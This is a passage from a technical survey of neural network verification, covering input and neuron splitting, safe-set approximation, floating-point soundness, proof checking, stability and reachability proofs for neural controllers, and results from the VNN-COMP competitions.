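| 0.5 | 15.28% in 8 s | 69.79% in 3 min |
| 0.25 | 59.09% in 55 min | 98.26% in 14 min |
| 0.125 | 97.13% in 3 h 34 min | 99.99% in 19 min |
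| None | 100% in 6 h 13 min | 100% in 17 min |

With no minimum width, the cutting may never end, as Urban and colleagues note, although it did end here.

Coverage falls quickly as networks grow. On census data with a 13-hour limit, the best coverage of the whole domain was 100% with 10 hidden neurons, 89% with 20 and 37% with 40. The size of the domain matters even more. For a network with 1,280 hidden neurons, Libra took about seven minutes to cover 99.9% of a region that made up 0.009% of the full domain. On half of the full domain, it ran out of time before it finished splitting the domain.

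### PREMAP: bounding the set of safe inputs

Clipping discards the part of an open cell where the property already holds, whereas Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, collect it. Their method uses the linear lower bound to find inputs that certainly satisfy the property and the linear upper bound to find inputs that certainly violate it. Suppose the bounds on the unit square are

x + y − 1 ≤ f ≤ x + y − 0.4,

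and the property is f ≥ 0. It holds wherever x + y ≥ 1, which is 50% of the square, and fails wherever x + y < 0.4, which is 8%. The other 42% is open.

The union of the certainly safe parts of all cells is an under-approximation of the safe set. The over-approximation contains every input that the upper bounds have not ruled out. PREMAP next cuts the cell with the largest estimated difference in volume between the approximation and the true set. It can stop at any time with a valid result. Zhang and colleagues prove that cutting a cell never shrinks the under-approximation, as long as the method does not adjust the slopes of the relaxation by random optimisation.

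Coverage here is the volume of the approximation divided by the volume of the true safe set, so a good under-approximation has coverage just below 1 and a good over-approximation just above it. On nine networks for avoiding vertical aircraft collisions, an exact method took 6,363 seconds on average and described the safe set with 131 polytopes (regions with flat sides). PREMAP covered 90.8% of the set with 15 polytopes in 10.8 seconds. On harder control tasks, the target coverage was 75%. Reaching it took 13 to 31 seconds for a cart-pole controller, and up to 590 seconds and 677 polytopes for a formation-flying controller.

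A partition can be useful even when the property is false. On one cart-pole problem, alpha-beta-CROWN correctly reported that the property failed, while PREMAP took 3.6 seconds to find two polytopes that contained 94.9% of the safe inputs.

PREMAP can also test whether at least a given share of the domain is safe. Zhang and colleagues prove that this test is sound with input splitting, and sound and complete with neuron splitting on piecewise-linear networks. For a collision-avoidance scenario where "clear of conflict" was the correct advice, PREMAP took 5.6 seconds to find a safe share of 90.8%, above the required 90%.

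The soundness proof assumes exact volumes, but the algorithm estimates them from random samples. The property is proved for every input in the polytopes, but the percentage of the input region they cover is only an estimate. This matters for one digit-recognition problem where alpha-beta-CROWN returned "unknown" and PREMAP reported 100% coverage, up to sampling error. If 10,000 random inputs all fall in the proved part, there is 95% confidence that the unproved part is below about 0.03% of the volume, but it could still contain a counterexample. *PREMAP2*, described in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, adds confidence intervals for these volumes.

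The three tools' coverage figures are not comparable:

| Tool | Coverage is a share of | Includes parts where the property fails? |
|---|---|---|
| Fairify | The number of cells | Yes |
| Libra | The volume of the domain | Yes |
| PREMAP (under-approximation) | The volume of the safe set | No |

### Why 99% of the volume may be much less in use

Open cells cluster near decision boundaries, where margins are small, and some systems spend most of their time there. Suppose a controller balances a pole by switching from pushing left to pushing right when the angle passes zero. The domain is angles from −1 to 1, and the verifier has proved every cell except those between −0.01 and 0.01. Coverage is 99% by volume, but the pole may spend most of its time in the unproved 1%.

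A good controller keeps the pole nearly upright, so small angles are the most common. If the angles follow a normal distribution around zero, coverage by probability depends on the standard deviation:

| Angles met in use | Probability of being in a proved cell |
|---|---|
| Uniform over the domain | 99% |
| Standard deviation 0.1 | 92% |
| Standard deviation 0.02 | 62% |
| Standard deviation 0.01 | 32% |

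If no region is more than r times as likely in use as under a uniform distribution, the unproved probability is at most r times the unproved volume. With a standard deviation of 0.02, r is about 40, so the unproved probability is at most 40%, and its actual value is 38%. Coverage may also be better in use than by volume if a classifier's usual inputs are far from any boundary.

Libra can weight its estimate of bias by an input distribution, and PREMAP2 also accepts non-uniform distributions. How well their results apply in practice then depends on how closely the chosen distribution matches the inputs the system will receive.

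### Rounding errors

The proofs so far treat the network as a function of real numbers, but computers round after almost every operation. Libra's theorem, for example, assumes real values, and Urban and colleagues say that floating-point networks would need a different bounding method.

Rounding can make a verifier's bounds wrong. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's verdict that a trained network was robust. The usual remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the computed range still contains the true real-valued output.

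Szász and colleagues show that this is not enough for a deployed network. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when computed from left to right, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³. The order 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. A verifier that uses the second order gets the range [1, 1], which is correct for real numbers but misses the 0 that another computer may produce. Verifying with higher precision does not help, because the deployed network still rounds. On parallel hardware, the order of additions may change from run to run.

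Szász and colleagues also built networks whose behavior depends on the order or precision of the arithmetic, and these misled every verifier they tested. The practical danger is therefore greatest when the network comes from an untrusted source.

Rounding errors are usually small for ordinary networks. Adding 50 numbers of size 1 in single precision gives an error of at most about 0.00015, although errors accumulate over the layers. A verifier could allow for this by requiring each lower bound to exceed a small positive threshold instead of zero. The threshold has to grow with the size of the numbers, which is why sums involving 2⁵³ are troublesome. Another option is to run the network in fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) is one example of continuing research on the problem.

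### Checking the proof independently

Verifiers can also contain ordinary programming errors, which benchmarks such as SoundnessBench try to expose. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) says that proving a whole verifier correct would be close to infeasible because mature verifiers are large and complex. Instead, the verifier can write out a proof of its result that a much simpler program, the proof checker, can confirm.

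A counterexample is enough to prove that a property fails, but a proof that no counterexample exists is larger. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes such a proof as a tree that mirrors the verifier's search. Each branch ends with evidence that it contains no counterexample.

If linear constraints Ax ≤ b describe a branch, a list of non-negative multipliers λ with λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0 proves that the branch is empty. Suppose a branch requires x ≤ 0.4 and −x ≤ −0.5. Multiplying both constraints by 1 and adding them gives 0 ≤ −0.1, which is impossible, so the branch is empty. Finding the multipliers may require a linear-programming solver, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

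The checker must also confirm that the branches cover the domain. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) treats each split as a step in the proof and combines the certified bounds from the branches into a bound for the parent cell. For example, if f is at least 0.2 in one half of a cell and at least 0.1 in the other, it is at least 0.1 in the whole cell.

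Input splitting should suit this approach well. The verifier could record the cuts and, for each final cell, the slopes α it used in the relaxation. The checker would then not have to repeat the search for good slopes or recompute the bounds that failed on larger cells. But it would still have to check every final cell, even if there were a billion of them.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's proof checker uses floating-point numbers, so rounding can affect the check as well. Exact fractions avoid this, and researchers have since built a checker that they also proved correct. Even an exact check confirms the property only for the network computed in real arithmetic, and the deployed network's outputs may still differ because of rounding.

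## Splitting the operating region of a neural controller

A neural controller has to work across its whole operating region, such as every angle and speed from which a pendulum might start, whereas a robustness proof for an image classifier usually covers a small box around one picture. The operating region is large, but it often has only two to twelve input dimensions, which suits input splitting. The margin varies enormously across the region and, in stability proofs, falls to zero at one point.

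### The decrease condition

A controller reads the state x of a physical system, such as its position and speed, and chooses an action that takes the system to a next state g(x). The equilibrium x* is the state where the controller should hold the system, so g(x*) = x*. To prove that the system settles there, engineers look for a Lyapunov function V, a kind of energy that is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else. Li and colleagues give the remaining condition as

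V(g(x)) < V(x) for every x other than x*.

In the standard form, f(x) = V(x) − V(g(x)). This expression contains the controller, the physics and two copies of V, which is often a neural network too. alpha-beta-CROWN bounds the whole expression at once by treating it as one chain of simple operations.

The condition usually holds only in a region around the equilibrium where V(x) is below some level ρ, and this region is not a box. Li and colleagues therefore prove that, for every x in a surrounding box, either V decreases and the next state stays in the box, or V(x) is at least ρ. A bound on V is enough to verify cells entirely outside the region. A cell that crosses the region's edge can still pass if V also decreases for some distance beyond the edge. If every cell passes, a system that starts in the region can never leave it, because V starts below ρ and only decreases.

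### Why cells near the equilibrium keep shrinking

At the equilibrium, V(g(x*)) and V(x*) are both zero, so the margin there is zero however good the controller is. Suppose each step halves the state, so g(x) = x/2, and let V(x) = x² on [−1, 1]. The true decrease is ¾x². On a cell [a, b] with a ≥ 0, plain intervals give a lower bound of

a² − b²/4,

which is above zero only if b is less than 2a. The cell [½, 1] just fails, but its two halves pass. The cell [0, ½] fails and so does every smaller cell that touches zero, because its bound is −b²/4. Each further halving settles two more cells on each side and leaves a smaller one open at the equilibrium.

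This example is mild because the error shrinks as fast as the margin. If the bounding error is a fixed multiple of the cell width, and the margin grows as the square of the distance r from the equilibrium, then the width must shrink in proportion to r². Reducing r tenfold then multiplies the number of cells at that distance by 10 for each state variable, or by 10,000 for four variables. With second-order bounds, the number stays the same, as in the cluster problem. However, no bound can verify the cell that contains the equilibrium.

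### What a tolerance or an excluded neighbourhood gives up

One remedy is to prove only that V(g(x)) − V(x) is below a small tolerance ε. In the example above, with ε = 10⁻⁶, the cells at the equilibrium pass after ten halvings. But this weaker condition allows V to rise by almost ε at every step, anywhere in the domain. Over a million steps, V could rise by almost 1.

Li and colleagues' sample code avoids most of this loss by requiring a decrease in proportion to V:

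V(g(x)) − V(x) + 0.1·V(x) < 10⁻⁶.

Each step then multiplies V by at most 0.9 and adds at most 10⁻⁶. As long as the system stays in the verified region, V eventually falls to about 10⁻⁵ or less. The only guarantee lost by allowing the tolerance is that the system reaches the equilibrium exactly.

The other remedy leaves out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium. For systems that change continuously in time, Li and colleagues check the decrease only where V lies between two levels, c₁ and c₂. They also check that the system cannot leave through the sides of the box. If V falls at a rate of at least κV, the system enters the inner region, where V ≤ c₁, within a time of

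ln(c₂/c₁)/κ

and stays there. With c₂ = 1, c₁ = 0.01 and κ = 0.1 per second, this takes at most 46 seconds. The proof does not cover what happens inside, where the system could circle the equilibrium forever. A smaller c₁ narrows this gap but brings back the small cells. Engineers can often close it with a separate argument, such as a linear approximation of the system at the equilibrium.

Even with such remedies, stability proofs can be very large, as the billion-cell quadrotor proofs in *Clip-and-Verify* show.

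### How errors grow over several time steps

Reachability analysis determines which states the system can reach after each step. It suits properties with a time limit, such as avoiding an obstacle for the next five seconds. The simplest method encloses the possible states after each step in a box and uses that box as the domain for the next step. *Closing the Loop* calls this concrete reachability and compares it to interval bound propagation along the time axis. Each step needs a lower and an upper bound for every state variable, so four variables and 50 steps require 400 bounding problems.

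The boxes lose information at every step. Suppose each step rotates a square of states by 45 degrees. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide, and the next step rotates the whole box, including its empty corners. After eight steps the true square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide.

Cutting the starting square into 16 cells and following each one separately reduces the final width from 16 times the true width to 4.75 times. The excess falls to a quarter because each cell is a quarter as wide as the square and its box grows by the same factor as the square's did. Everett and colleagues' later method, Reach-LP, bounds the controller with linear relaxation. With this kind of split, it had about a tenth of the excess of Reach-SDP, a method based on semidefinite programming, and took half the computing time.

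Symbolic reachability avoids much of the loss without splitting. It carries linear bounds in terms of the starting state through all the steps, as linear relaxation does through the layers of a network. For the turning square, the result is exact. With a neural controller and nonlinear dynamics, each step still adds some relaxation error, and the method needs ranges from a concrete pass to set up its relaxations.

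### Cutting at later time steps

A verifier that follows a system over time can split the set of states at any step, not just the first. Suppose that by step 15 a car's possible headings cover a range over which the sine function bends strongly. Splitting the heading at step 15 tightens the relaxation there directly, while a split at the start affects that step only indirectly. However, the verifier must then compute new ranges for each half at all the following steps.

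*Closing the Loop*, published in September 2026, introduces CLIPPER, a branch-and-bound method that can split the starting states, later states or neurons. The paper compares splitting at any step with splitting only at the start, stopping both at 96 cells. It measures the volume of the final set of states.

| Benchmark | State variables | Cuts at the start only | Cuts at any step |
|---|---|---|---|
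| Unicycle | 4 | 86 s, volume 7.39 × 10⁻⁶ | 108 s, volume 5.40 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Attitude control | 6 | 2,272 s, volume 4.53 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,619 s, volume 2.71 × 10⁻⁷ |

The final volume was smaller by a factor of 1.4 in four dimensions and 1.7 in six, so each side was only about 8% shorter, and this took 15% to 25% more time. The test does not show whether cuts at the start would have produced equally small volumes if given that extra time.

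### Results on the ARCH-COMP benchmarks

ARCH-COMP is an annual competition for tools that verify control systems. *Closing the Loop* used the 12 neural-controller problems from the 2025 competition, converted to discrete time steps. CLIPPER ran on a desktop computer with a mid-range graphics card. CORA encloses states in zonotopes, and immrax uses intervals.

| Problem | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax |
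|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 60.4 s | 10.0 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | No result | 20.0 s |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | 14.6 s | No result | 61.1 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 s | 13.3 s | No result |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 30 | 865.1 s | 265.1 s | No result |
| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 30 | 105.5 s | 7.4 s | No result |
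| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | No result | No result | No result |

CLIPPER produced results on 10 of the 12 problems, CORA on eight and immrax on seven. The property is false on four of the 12 problems, including the airplane, so the times for those four are for computing the reachable states. CLIPPER proved six of the eight true properties.

The number of state variables does not reliably predict verification time. The four-variable navigation problem took CLIPPER about 60 times as long as the twelve-variable airplane problem. In the unicycle and navigation problems, the set of states rotates as the vehicle's heading changes. CLIPPER encloses this set in axis-aligned boxes and needs more cuts to offset the extra width, while CORA's zonotopes can rotate with the set. Verification time also depends on the controller. On the navigation task, a network trained to resist small input changes was 8 times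 faster to verify with CLIPPER and 36 times faster with CORA, probably because its output varies more smoothly.

The navigation results also provide some evidence about uneven refinement. immrax failed with its standard grid of 15 × 15 starting positions, while CORA, which cuts the starting set recursively, succeeded. The evidence for recursive cutting is weak because the two tools also enclose states differently.

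CLIPPER scored both neuron cuts and state cuts but never chose a neuron cut on these problems. Most of the error came from the physics, and on the unicycle only 7 of the controller's 500 neurons were unstable at first.

A harder test used an emergency braking system that takes camera images as input. Earlier work had divided the range of distances and speeds into a 100 × 100 grid and left 3,868 cells undecided. *Closing the Loop* settled 1,116 of them. A simple physical argument was enough for 1,105 of these, because the car loses some speed at every step even without braking, so with enough distance it must stop in time. Bounding the network settled only the other 11. The image experiments took 120 GPU-hours in total.

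### Working backwards from the unsafe states

Forward reachability can fail when a robot may pass an obstacle on either side. If some states in the starting region lead left and others right, a single convex set around all the possible positions also covers the obstacle. Splitting the starting region along the line where the robot's choice changes would help, but any cell that straddles the line still contains states that lead left and states that lead right.

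Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, start from the obstacle instead and look for all the states from which the controller would drive the robot into it. If none of these states lies in the starting region, the robot is safe. Running a network backwards is difficult because many inputs can give the same output. A ReLU output of zero, for example, could come from any negative input. For systems with linear dynamics, the method works around this in three steps:

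1. Ignore the network and find every state from which some allowed action leads to the obstacle.
2. Compute linear bounds on the network's action over a box around those states.
3. Keep only the states from which an action within these bounds leads to the obstacle.

For example, suppose a robot at position x moves to x + u, where the controller chooses u between −1 and 1, and an obstacle occupies [4, 5]. Some choice of u takes the robot into the obstacle from any x in [3, 6]. Now suppose the bounds show that the controller always chooses u between −1 and −0.5 when x is in [3, 6]. The robot can then hit the obstacle only from [4.5, 6], so starting anywhere in [3, 4.4] is safe for that step. To cover several steps, the calculation continues backwards from [4.5, 6].

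The estimate must contain every dangerous state, so loose network bounds make it too large. Splitting the box in step 2 into cells tightens the bounds. Rober and colleagues found that guided partitioning reduced the excess faster than a uniform grid did.

### BernBRS: cutting states and neurons together

*BernBRS*, published in November 2026, simultaneously computes an inner set of states that all lead to the target and an outer set that contains every state that leads there. The user can stop the computation after any round, as long as the outer set includes all the undecided pieces. The method requires networks whose activations are Bernstein polynomials, smooth curves that are easy to bound on any interval.

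Each round takes the open pieces with the largest estimated volume and bounds them together on a graphics processor. If a piece remains undecided, the method compares two kinds of cut. The relaxation error of a neuron is roughly proportional to the square of its range, so halving the range removes about three quarters of that neuron's contribution θ to the gap between the bounds. An input that accounts for a share S of the neuron's range removes about

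θ · (1 − (1 − S/2)²),

but it does so for every neuron at once, and the method adds up these savings.

Suppose n neurons contribute equally to the error and each of d inputs accounts for 1/d of every range. An input cut then reduces the total error by about nθ/d and a neuron cut reduces it by ¾θ, so the input cut is better when n is more than about ¾d. This usually favors input cuts for controllers, which have few inputs and many neurons. Neuron cuts become more competitive if a few neurons cause most of the error.

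When the method selects neuron cuts, it can restrict several neurons at once. With many inputs, a neuron's computed range is much wider than the values it usually takes, so halving the range leaves almost all the volume in one half. A joint cut instead creates one piece in which every chosen neuron stays within a narrow central interval, and puts the rare values above and below those intervals in separate pieces. For p neurons, this creates at most 2p + 1 pieces, while cutting every range into three would create 3ᵖ.

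The control test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot with 17 state variables and 6 actions, and a controller with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. The robot fell in 8 of 50 trial runs. *BernBRS* analysed five of the falls, working back from each over 1 to 20 steps, or up to one second. With two sizes of starting box, this made 200 analyses, which took 12.4 GPU-hours, or about 3.7 minutes each. Input cuts made up 99.6% of all cuts, as the comparison of scores suggests.

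The problem is much harder in high dimensions, as with image classifiers that have 784 or 3,072 inputs. With up to 400 cuts, the inner set covered between 2% and 85% of the true set on average, depending on the network. Rober and colleagues' partitioning method, adapted to compute an inner set and given similar time, made about ten times as many cuts but found no inner set in any of 108 runs.

The HalfCheetah guarantees hold only for a simplified model. *BernBRS* replaced the simulator's physics with a linear approximation along each recorded fall. For one of the five falls, the path used for the approximation differed from the recorded states by up to 1.6 times the half-width of the smaller box. Extending a guarantee to the original system would require a proven limit on the difference between the model and that system's dynamics.

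### Proving that a network matches the real dynamics

Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) compute such a limit for neural network models in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*. Let h(x) be the true dynamics and N(x) the network trained to imitate them. The method checks whether every output of N stays within ε of the matching output of h throughout the domain. If so, the real system behaves like the network plus a disturbance of at most ε, so a proof that allows for this disturbance also covers the real system.

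In each cell, the method replaces h with its first-order Taylor expansion, the linear function that matches its value and slope at the cell's centre, plus a guaranteed range for the remaining error. Marabou, the complete solver from the section on parallel refinement, then looks for an input where the network could be more than ε away from h. Two different events lead to a cut:

- The range of the Taylor error is wider than ε. The method cuts the cell at once, without running the solver.
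- Marabou finds an apparent violation, but evaluating the real h at that input shows that the network is within ε. The violation comes from the Taylor error, so a smaller cell may remove it.

If the violation is real, the method records it as a counterexample and does not cut the cell again.

For example, let h(x) = x² on [−1, 1] and ε = 0.1. In a cell of half-width r, the Taylor error lies between 0 and r². The first test cuts the domain into four cells of half-width 0.25, where the error is at most 0.0625. Suppose the network is 0.05 too low at the centre of one of them. Marabou must allow for a difference of 0.1125, so it reports a violation, although the real difference there is only 0.05. After another cut, the Taylor error is at most 0.016. If the network is never off by more than 0.05, the total is at most 0.066, and both halves pass.

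The method verifies each output separately, with its own partition. In a model of a jet engine with state variables x and y, the two outputs are

−y − 1.5x² − 0.5x³ − 0.1 and 3x − y.

The first output is curved only in x, so cutting y does not reduce its Taylor error. The second output is linear, so its Taylor expansion is exact and one cell is enough. A shared partition would apply the first output's cuts to the second as well.

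To choose an axis to cut, the method moves a short distance from the centre along each input that enters the output nonlinearly, measures the Taylor error there, and gives priority to the axis with the largest error. This test can miss errors that appear only when two inputs change together. For h = xy, the Taylor error is the product of the distances from the centre along x and along y, so both axes score zero even if the error at the cell's corners is large. The method should not get stuck, because it eventually cuts every axis along which the network is nonlinear, mainly to make the problem easier for Marabou to solve.

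The workers share a stack of cells. Each takes the newest cell and tries to settle it. A worker that has to split its cell puts both halves back on the stack. Mathiesen and colleagues chose this newest-first order to save memory. For users who mainly want counterexamples, they suggest ranking cells by error relative to volume.

They compared the method with dReal, a general solver for nonlinear formulas, on an eight-thread desktop processor with a limit of one hour. These networks had three hidden layers of 64 neurons:

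| System | Inputs | Tolerance ε | Certified approximation | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 1 | 0.007 | 0.56 s | 459 s |
| Jet engine | 2 | 0.012 | 19.3 s | Timed out |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 0.25 | 48.8 s | Timed out |
| Coupled sine waves | 2 | 0.02 | 69.1 s | Timed out |
| Steam governor | 3 | 0.06 | 69.5 s | Timed out |
| Low-thrust spacecraft | 7 | Not listed | 94.5 s | Timed out |

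The method proved the property on the whole domain in every case. Its advantage depends on network size. With one hidden layer of 12 neurons, both methods took 0.02 seconds on the water tank. The spacecraft result is hard to interpret because the paper lists neither the tolerance nor the domain, and a loose tolerance or a small domain would need few cuts even with seven inputs.

Another test covered a network that predicts 50 future states of a two-variable system from its starting state. In 163 seconds, the method proved that the predictions were accurate to within 0.1 on 99.03% of the domain and found 29 counterexamples. These came from only two starting states near a corner of the domain, and each gave wrong predictions at many steps. Because the method stops splitting a cell once it finds a counterexample, the remaining 0.97% may include many starting states with accurate predictions.

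The most computationally demanding test compared two networks: a large one with 4.2 million parameters, trained to model the Lorenz system, and a small one with 67,000 parameters that imitated the large one. The Lorenz system is a standard example of chaos with three state variables. A ReLU network has no second derivative at its kinks, so the method used linear relaxation instead of Taylor expansions to enclose the large network. Proving that the two networks' outputs stay within 0.6 of each other on a domain 60 units wide in each direction took 89 hours and 3.5 million cells, or about 11 cells per second on a desktop processor.

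## How the strategies compare in cost

A uniform grid bounds many small cells where one large cell would have been enough. Adaptive bisection avoids most of this, but it also bounds every cell that it later splits, so it computes almost twice as many bounds as the grid if the whole domain needs the finest cells. When some regions are harder to verify than others, it usually computes far fewer. For the robot arm, 15 cells were enough instead of 729.

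A grid also requires the user to choose a cell width in advance. The user can start with a coarse grid and double the number of pieces per axis until verification succeeds. With five inputs, each doubling multiplies the number of cells by 32, so all the failed attempts together add only about 3% to the work of the final one. But the final grid may have almost 32 times as many cells as a grid with the widest cells that would have worked. The main advantage of a grid is that its cells can be bounded independently, so a verifier can process them all at once.

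The time per cell depends mainly on the size of the network and the bounding method. In the *Clip-and-Verify* tests, alpha-beta-CROWN processed more than a million cells per second on the small control networks of the lsnc benchmark. The GPU method in *Fast and Complete*, which splits neurons and ran on older hardware, processed about 150 subproblems per second on hard image problems. An image verifier therefore has to reach a result with far fewer subproblems in the same time.

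### Why input splitting fails with many inputs

A neuron in the first layer computes w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d + b, and the width of its range is the sum of |wᵢ|(uᵢ − lᵢ) over the d inputs. Each input contributes 1/d of that width on average, so halving one input's range reduces the width by an average of 1/(2d), which is 10% for five inputs and 0.06% for the 784 pixels of a small digit image.

The cut stabilises an unstable neuron in one of the halves only if zero lies in the part of the neuron's range that the cut removes. Suppose a layer has 20 unstable neurons, and zero is equally likely to fall anywhere in their ranges. With five inputs, a cut stabilises an average of two of these neurons in each half. With 784 inputs, it stabilises one neuron in about one of every 78 halves, which leaves the verifier with two problems almost as hard as the original.

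The table compares an ACAS Xu network with a digit classifier that has ten hidden layers of 20 neurons.

| | ACAS Xu | Digit classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 5 | 784 |
| ReLUs | 300 | 200 |
| Average share of a first-layer range removed by one input cut | 10% | 0.06% |
| Cells after halving every input once | 32 | About 10²³⁶ |
| Most neuron splits on any one branch | 300 | 200 |

Each neuron split fixes at least one neuron, regardless of the number of inputs. On the digit classifier, a branch of neuron splits ends after at most 200 levels, while 784 levels of input cuts would only halve each pixel's range once. On ACAS Xu, 35 levels of input cuts are enough to divide each input's range into 128 pieces.

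Neuron splitting has its own weakness, because its cost depends on how the network represents a function as well as on the function itself. Suppose a neuron is always active and its value z lies between 0 and 2. Replacing it with

1 + ReLU(z − 1) − ReLU(1 − z)

gives the same value, but now there are two unstable neurons. With both lower slopes at ½, the linear relaxation of this expression is off by ½ in each direction. The 2026 competition included a benchmark, Relusplitter, that makes existing problems harder by destabilising neurons without changing what the network computes. Of its 120 instances, alpha-beta-CROWN solved all and PyRAT solved 94.

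### A controlled comparison from 2020

Wu and colleagues ran the same solver, Marabou, with each kind of splitting on 680 queries. The 180 ACAS Xu queries covered four properties on all 45 networks. Another 200 tested whether small changes in a camera image could cause errors in networks that estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway. These networks had 128 or 2,048 inputs. The last 300 tested digit classifiers with 784 inputs and 100 to 400 ReLUs. Each query had a one-hour limit.

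| Solved queries | Ordinary Marabou, 1 core | Input splitting, 8 cores | Neuron splitting, 8 cores | Neurify, 8 cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (180) | 141 | 175 | 170 | 172 |
| Aircraft taxiing (200) | 175 | 144 | 181 | 181 |
| Digits (300) | 151 | 97 | 203 | 180 |
| All (680) | 467 | 416 | 554 | 533 |

Ordinary Marabou also splits neurons during its search, but it works on the whole domain as one problem. It ran on one core with 8 gigabytes of memory, while the other versions ran on eight cores with 64 gigabytes, so some of the improvement on ACAS Xu may come from the extra hardware. On the digits, input splitting did worse than leaving the domain whole, even with eight times as many cores.

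The loss on the digits came entirely from proofs, which fell from 140 to 78. Counterexamples rose from 11 to 19, perhaps because the workers searched different parts of the domain at once.

The time limits in Split-and-Conquer help explain the lost proofs. Ordinary Marabou took 460 seconds per proof on average. Suppose a query on the 200-ReLU network takes that long, and that splitting a pixel's range makes it no easier. The time limit starts at 20 seconds and grows by half after each time-out, so it takes eight rounds to exceed 460 seconds. By then Split-and-Conquer would have split the original eight cells into more than 500,000, each still taking 460 seconds to solve.

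Neuron splitting was the safer default because it solved only five fewer ACAS Xu queries than input splitting but 106 more digit queries. Wu and colleagues calculated that using input splitting on ACAS Xu and neuron splitting on the image networks would have solved 559 queries, five more than neuron splitting alone.

### Eager and lazy splitting

Neurify and Marabou also differ in when they split. On ACAS Xu, Neurify computes a quick bound for a cell and splits the cell as soon as the bound fails. After the initial division into eight cells, Marabou's Split-and-Conquer splits a cell only if Marabou has searched it for at least 30 seconds without reaching a verdict. Within a cell, Marabou also tries to repair a violated ReLU before splitting on it.

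Neurify proved 133 ACAS Xu properties in an average of 11 seconds each, while Marabou with input splitting proved 130 in an average of 377 seconds. But Neurify found only 39 of the 45 counterexamples, because it relied on random samples. Across all three benchmarks, Neurify solved many queries very quickly but very few after the first 1,500 seconds. Wu and colleagues suggest that the number of regions grows exponentially when a verifier splits eagerly, and that lazy splitting starts more slowly but eventually solves more queries.

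Suppose one bound takes 0.01 seconds and a complete solver needs 300 seconds for the whole domain. An eager verifier that has to build a full tree with 13 levels of cuts computes 16,383 bounds in 164 seconds, so it is faster than the solver. With 14 levels it takes 328 seconds and is slightly slower. With 20 levels it takes almost six hours.

Eager splitting therefore suits problems where each split helps a lot, usually those with few inputs. Marabou followed this pattern in these tests. It normally tried 20 repairs before splitting on a ReLU, but only one for networks with at most ten inputs. Graphics processors have since made eager splitting more attractive by reducing the time per bound.

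### Results from the annual competition

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* ranks seven tools in its final results. The top tool was alpha-beta-CROWN, followed by NeuralSAT, then PyRAT and CORA. NeuralSAT adapts conflict-based search from logic solvers.

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition. Ladner and colleagues report that alpha-beta-CROWN won again, with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points in the regular track. Vibecheck, a new tool, came second with 2,279. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. PyRAT scored 1,814, NeuralSAT 1,726, NNV 1,150 and CORA 1,056.

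Like PyRAT, alpha-beta-CROWN splits inputs on some problems and neurons on others. In the *Clip-and-Verify* tests, it split inputs on ACAS Xu, lsnc and nn4sys, and neurons on image classifiers.

The next table shows how many instances each tool solved on seven of the 2026 benchmarks. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic entrant that searches for counterexamples and then applies linear relaxation, without splitting. A dash means the tool solved nothing or did not enter.

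| Benchmark | Inputs | Instances | alpha-beta-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | CORA | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice networks | 2 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 31 | – |
| Aircraft taxiing (LinearizeNN) | 4 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 15 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 184 | 92 |
| Controller stability (LSNC-ReLU) | 6 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 8 | – | – |
| Sentence classification | 30 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,047 | 897 | 823 |
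| CIFAR-100 images | 3,072 | 200 | 160 | 158 | 119 | – | 33 |
| Malware images | About 4,000 | 150 | 150 | 148 | 146 | 126 | 149 |

Difficulty depends on more than the number of inputs. The malware classifiers have thousands of inputs, yet SuperSimple solved all but one instance because the first bounds were tight enough. The stability benchmark has only six inputs, but alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck were the only tools that proved anything on it. PyRAT solved eight instances, all by finding counterexamples. The benchmark's time limits averaged only 27 seconds, so some of the other tools might have proved some instances with longer limits.

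Results on the ACAS Xu benchmark give a rough idea of what splitting and tight bounds each contribute. Of the 139 properties that hold, SuperSimple proved 54 using linear relaxation without splitting. Agate, which combines input splitting with the looser bounds of plain intervals, proved 85. The three leading tools proved all 139. Loose bounds with splitting were therefore more useful here than tight bounds without it, though SuperSimple and Agate also ran on different hardware.

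ACAS Xu is now easy for the best tools. PyRAT proved the first property on all 45 networks in a total of about 73 seconds, excluding start-up time. ReluVal needed 4.1 hours for the same task in 2018, and Reluplex needed more than 123 hours in 2017. Better algorithms and faster hardware both contributed to the speedup, but these figures don't show how much each contributed. A few instances still take longer. For the second property on one network, alpha-beta-CROWN took 12.9 seconds and PyRAT took 13.1, while CORA ran out of time after nearly two minutes.

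Image networks remain harder to verify. To build one benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 60,000 properties of networks trained to be provably robust and found that 5% timed out after 1,000 seconds. The organisers selected 60 instances from these networks, of which alpha-beta-CROWN solved 38 and Vibecheck solved 33.

### Why several verifiers can be better than one

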